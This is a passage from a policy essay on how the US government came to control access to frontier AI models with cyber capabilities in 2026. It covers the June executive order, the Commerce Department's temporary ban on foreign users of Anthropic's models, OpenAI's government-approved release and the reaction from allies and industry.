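At that pace, defenders can't find and fix every flaw during a head start. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in the spring with one of the world's best models, and in November Bot Mutiny reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more in Firefox that Mozilla rated high in severity. Some may have been in new code, and the earlier search had missed the rest. OpenAI told Mozilla about them, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards.

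## When governments decide who gets access

In April 2026 Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. By July, American officials were reportedly choosing who could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had not passed a law giving them that role.

### The June executive order

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, but cancelled the signing because he disliked parts of the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

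The May draft would have let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a voluntary process. Agencies first create classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security points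 out that Trump couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing without a statutory basis.

The 30-day review comes before trusted partners get the model, so defenders have to wait too, though press reports often describe it as a review before public release. If systems take three months on average to get a fix, as in the earlier illustration, a 30-day wait would have raised the share of systems still exposed after Glasswing's first head start from 10% to 14%. That is a modest drawback if officials use the month to protect something important.

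A foreign government might worry more about what else the NSA does with that month, since the agency both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model it receives early, but doesn't specify whether they prohibit hacking other countries.

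### The ban on foreign users

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Within a day of the order, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

The department apparently acted on a report from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, about a way to bypass the safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Officials had worried since April that hackers could use Mythos to attack critical networks, and a group linked to China had reportedly already gained access to it. But Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

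The worry about Mythos was reasonable, given how well it had done in British government tests. A reliable way to bypass Fable's safeguards would also have been serious, because the two models have the same weights. But both American and foreign criminals could have used it. Security was therefore a stronger reason to restrict Fable for everyone than to restrict it by nationality.

### What an export control can reach

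The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one quickly, without first publishing a general rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* centers on whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This makes sense for a blueprint, and it would probably cover model weights. But someone who sends Fable a prompt receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In 2016 it also said that potential access alone doesn't count as receiving a technology.

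The government's best reply is that foreign users could distil the model, that is, train their own model on its outputs. Anthropic had warned about this for months, which helped the case for restricting its own product. The Harvard essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed export rules still don't cover that version. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

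The choice of rule was also odd, because the letter applied to foreigners from every country but cited a provision about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23.

In Shevlane's terms, export rules mainly control the copying of technology, whereas Washington was trying to control its use.

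The directive worked because Anthropic is an American company that could switch the models off; a similar letter to Z.ai would have had no effect. Anthropic couldn't recall answers that foreign users had already saved.

Sorting users by nationality is much harder than blocking a country. A provider can estimate a customer's location from a payment card and network address, but not their citizenship. The directive covered everyone who was not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere. So a Chinese citizen living lawfully in Seattle could have kept access, but a British engineer visiting for a week could not.

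Business accounts add another difficulty because hundreds of employees may share one, or a company may build the model into a product and pass its answers on to customers unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic could have demanded identity documents from every user, but that would have taken time. It would also have kept out honest foreigners more easily than people willing to commit fraud, and Chinese developers had already obtained Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

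### Defenders, foreign staff and allies

Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the ban applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also created a problem for customers with foreigners on their security teams. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that such a blunt restriction could slow patching and push people towards less visible workarounds.

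On June 14 more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Some of them had a commercial interest in getting the models back, but the complaint was accurate. Anthropic had added about 150 organisations to Glasswing only ten days before the directive, which cut off their access to its best model.

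By then, Glasswing included organisations in Japan and South Korea. The European Union (EU) negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June, and the EU lost that access within days.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it was the version with safeguards, perhaps because officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted the classifiers. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the government to give Mythos to more organisations, including foreign ones.

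American defenders on the short list lost access for two weeks, and their foreign counterparts lost it for longer. Nobody has published evidence that the ban prevented an attack, though this would be hard to show even if it had. The harm to defenders and customers is much better documented than any benefit.

### Twenty approved customers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the day Mythos returned, but only to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. The company said it didn't think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

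OpenAI also said that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen dangers, even though the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and didn't cross the company's risk threshold. This safety reason makes the phased release sound partly voluntary, but Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8, twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

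No published order forced OpenAI to wait. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request was hard to refuse because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of American politics, calling the arrangement an involuntary system of preapproval. The argument is persuasive because OpenAI followed a procedure it had publicly objected to.

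Citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported in mid-July that officials were now dictating which companies could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin adds that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak required government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle (*The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

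A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. That could be true even if officials choose who gets a model early, since they can do so without formally approving its release. The June order provides for developers and officials to choose partners together. The important question is whether a developer can refuse the government's choices and release the model anyway, which few would want to try after June.

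Critics also worried about favouritism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress imagined an administration giving one political party's campaign early access to a model and refusing the other, but offered no evidence that this had happened. Anthropic's case is more concrete, because the Pentagon had been in a legal dispute with the company since February and had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Without published criteria, outsiders couldn't easily rule out a connection between that dispute and the June directive, even if there was none.

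### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The same order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, in consultation with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks late.

The clearinghouse coordinates searches so that companies don't all scan the same program. It also checks whether reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first, and helps distribute the patches. This is a sensible response to the backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software, because fewer duplicates and false alarms would save maintainers time.

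But they would still have to write the fixes. The order also directed budget officials to look for grant money to develop AI tools that detect flaws. More money for detection would mostly add to the number of flaws waiting to be fixed.

Foreign intelligence services also have a strong reason to break into a central list of unfixed flaws, and allies may wonder whether the NSA will always want a useful flaw repaired. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates repairs, but the text contains no public promise that it will report every flaw it learns of.

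### The rules in December 2026

Officials finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models by the order's August 1 deadline, but the White House wouldn't say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The administration met large technology companies to discuss the framework on August 4. The next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

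In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out. By October 13 the text was still secret, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

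The June order therefore remains the main public guide to the rules. Under the order, a developer may show the government a powerful model before releasing it but doesn't need a licence. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it could try to impose new ones by letter, since no court ruling or new law prevents it. The autumn's releases give some idea of how the system works in practice.

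| Model | First release | Who could use it at first | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | Some cyber defenders, then other trusted partners | Paying developers and businesses by November 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Everyone, with safeguards on hacking and biology | Same day |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Organisations that apply and pass Anthropic's checks | None |
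| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Paying ChatGPT users and developers using the API | Same day |

When Google announced Carbon, it said it was taking part in the government's voluntary testing, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. It released the model to defenders first, roughly the sequence in the June order. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reported wider access thirteen days later. Under the terms of Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on organisations and requires them to track which employees use the model. Organisations may give access only to their own security teams and can't resell it. Vetting organisations is more practical than asking a developer to establish every user's nationality, because an employer already knows its staff.

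OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra without limiting it to selected customers (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Instead it tightened the safeguards against hacking, and said these might hinder some legitimate security research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). Anthropic still sells one underlying model in two versions. It invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for one of them, Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

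These releases look much less like a licensing system than GPT-5.6's release did in June. The public got access immediately or within two weeks, and each company used a different method. But release dates don't show how long officials had a model beforehand, or whether a developer changed its plans after a private conversation. The government may have relaxed its control, or companies may have learned to satisfy officials before announcing anything.

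### Does vetting cost America its lead?

Sacks argued that Trump had promised to win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. On a podcast, he said Anthropic had alarmed Washington about Mythos, but acknowledged "some truth" in its account of the model's hacking abilities.

Raschka estimates that in early December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed one. A 30-day delay to each American release would use up about a third of that gap, and the 90-day delay in the May draft would have used up nearly all of it. This helps explain why industry fought over the length of the delay.

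But Raschka measures the gap between released models. A developer waiting for officials can keep using its own model and training the next one, so a fixed delay can narrow that gap without slowing research. Chatham House criticises the restrictions for this reason, saying that a clampdown right before release doesn't slow development at the frontier. If so, vetting would do less for safety than its supporters hope, but Sacks's warning would also be weaker.

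The delay could still slow research indirectly. Developers need revenue to pay for computing power. Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, also told Axios that companies had improved quickly because they kept overtaking one another. The investor Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish". But a delay would also slow rivals that distil American models.

Many of the people Axios interviewed objected more to the unpredictability than to government involvement itself. Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". A developer can plan for a 30-day review but not for a letter that arrives three days after launch. Such a letter also gives the developer less reason to volunteer information. An anonymous legal expert asked Bloomberg Government why a developer would cooperate if it thought the government's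 tests were inaccurate and might lead to a ban.

### Mixed signals to allies

Chatham House argues that Washington's changes of policy undermined cooperation with its allies. In early June the administration asked developers to join voluntary testing, and three days later it told government agencies to drop AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. A week after that, it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's models, then lifted the ban before the month ended. Meanwhile, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI. This made it hard for allies to tell whether Washington saw them as partners or risks.

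Cutting off allies also deprives the United States of information. Britain's AI Security Institute has produced some of the best public evidence on what Mythos and its Chinese competitors can do. It can't compare them without access to the American models. Allies also run software and networks that American companies depend on, so a flaw that a Japanese or German defender fixes may protect Americans too.

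The restrictions are easier to defend if allied access is likely to leak. Each additional partner is another organisation that a Chinese spy could infiltrate, and contractors had already misused access to Mythos Preview. But this is a reason to check each organisation's security, wherever it is based, because some foreign companies would pass a check that many American ones would fail.

### Did customers turn to Chinese models?

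When Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2, it appealed to customers worried about losing access, writing that frontier intelligence shouldn't be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% on the Monday after the ban. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American restrictions could help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models.

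The share price is weak evidence of a change in demand, because the new model came out at the same time. Gordon's better evidence is from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The four most-used models there in the week of the ban were all Chinese, from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. But the ban came on a Friday, so most of that week's use preceded it, and Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on the platform.

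Axios reported later in June that use of Chinese open models had surged in recent weeks, and attributed this to customers trying to cut costs. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Customers who would switch because of that difference would have done so regardless of the Commerce Department's actions. OpenRouter's figures also omit people who download a model and run it themselves, as a government worried about being cut off would want to do.

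There is good evidence that Chinese models were gaining users, but little that the ban caused it. Comparing foreign and American customers before and after June 12 would give better evidence, because low prices attracted both groups while the directive targeted only foreigners. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Anthropic's suspension also cut off Americans.

The ban may have influenced plans more than purchases. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge said no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to explore alternatives, including France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and capable Chinese models. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to build Korean-language models. Sung Kim, founder of the start-up Upstage, said the country needed to become as self-reliant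 as possible.

Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. Ten days after this was reported, OpenAI limited its newest model to customers the US government had approved, apparently all of them American.
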